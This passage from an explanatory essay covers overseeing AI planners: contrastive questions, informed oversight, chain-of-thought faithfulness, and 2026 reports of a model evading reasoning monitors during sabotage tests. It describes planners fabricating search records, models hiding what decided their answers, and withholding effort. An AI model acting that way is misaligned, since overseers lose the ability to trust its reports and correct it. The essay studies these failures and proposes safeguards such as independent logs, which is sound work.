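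A planner can follow a suggestion without really testing it. For example, a planner told to send a truck to a certain town might just add a pointless trip there and back. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure that the suggested action helps achieve the goal.

They also studied what people want to know about plans. Fifteen participants watched videos of three planning tasks and asked 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why", 6 with "what" and 5 with "how". Krarup and colleagues classed 151 of the 168, or 89.9%, as contrastive questions about particular decisions in the plan. The most common types were:

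| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why do this at all? | 75 |
| Why do this and not that other action? | 35 |
| Why not do this? | 17 |

The rest of the 151 were about the timing or order of actions. A statistical test strongly favored "why" questions, but it treated all 168 questions as independent when they came from only 15 people. The pattern is so lopsided that this probably doesn't matter. People asked much more often about actions in the plan than about missing ones. In the repair example, both kinds of question can uncover A and B, but a planner's strangest omissions may be actions nobody thinks to ask about.

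The method is practical only if the answers also come quickly. Krarup and colleagues generated random questions about 12 standard planning problems, ten of each type per problem. The added constraints had no significant effect on how long the planner took to find a first plan. But a first plan can be poor, and a good answer may take much longer. In a second, more qualitative study, they observed people using the system and concluded that it helped them explore alternatives.

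### A thorough search or an account of one

Contrastive questions test a planner's results, but Krarup and colleagues point out that such questions can't directly reveal how the planner searched. To learn that, the overseer needs the planner's own account of its search, and may have no way to tell whether that account is true.

This is a case of what Paul Christiano calls the *informed oversight* problem, in which an overseer has to judge an AI system's work while knowing less about it than the system does. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that even an overseer smarter than the AI can have this problem, because while working, the AI may have had thoughts that the overseer didn't.

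Suppose an AI fills in part of a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but probably in a different way, so it can't tell whether the AI's numbers belong to any complete solution. If they do, the AI can prove it by showing the rest of its solution.

In another of Arbital's examples, the overseer asks for a random string of symbols. Instead of choosing one at random, the AI could take a short phrase and scramble it with a *one-way function*, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. The result looks just as random. Anyone who knows the phrase can prove that the AI cheated, but an honest AI has no short proof that it chose its string at random.

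A search record contains claims of both kinds. A planner that says it found a plan worth 74 points can show that plan. But if it says it searched for an hour and found nothing better than B, C and D, it is in the same position as the AI with the random string. A planner that searched for a minute and invented the rest could submit the same record, and a manager who doesn't know about A and B would have no reason to doubt it.

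The obvious remedy is to let the overseer see the planner's thoughts. But then the overseer has to understand how the planner thinks.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, would be an excellent record of the search if it faithfully showed how the model reached its plan.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what decided their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, it had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a model's reasoning can look complete while leaving out what decided the answer. A planner's stated reason for rejecting a plan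 could be misleading in the same way.

An overseer may still learn a lot from incomplete reasoning, especially if the model can't easily control what it writes. In mid-2025, a group of researchers, including several from OpenAI, called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo.

*OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes encouraging results from March 2026. OpenAI gave 13 models simple instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase. The models mostly failed to follow them across more than 13,000 tasks. A model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning will probably find it hard to hide a plan there.

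Six months later this was less true. Forkast reports that the score for control over reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release in September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information, and when testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A model may also withhold effort without revealing this in its written reasoning.

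OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Astra may behave better, but if the flags depended partly on reading its reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehavior the monitors missed. Because the tests looked for misbehavior, they are only indirect evidence about whether a model fully reports the plans it rejected.

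Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which pass information through the same layers of the model repeatedly before producing the next piece of text, so the model can do more of its work without putting it into words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until humans can't read any of a model's reasoning steps. OpenAI itself concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

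For planning, one such method is to collect records that the planner doesn't write. If a planner has to use a separate program to calculate the value of each plan, that program can log every plan it receives and the time it received it. As long as the planner can't access the log, it can't add searches that it never ran. It could still pad the log by submitting thousands of poor plans, so the overseer should check which plans the planner tried as well as how many.

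An overseer who already knows of an alternative can also test the planner by not mentioning it and seeing whether the planner finds it. For example, a manager may have found a plan that consists of A and B. If the planner instead submits B, C and D with a long account of an exhaustive search, the manager has reason to distrust the planner's accounts of its searches.
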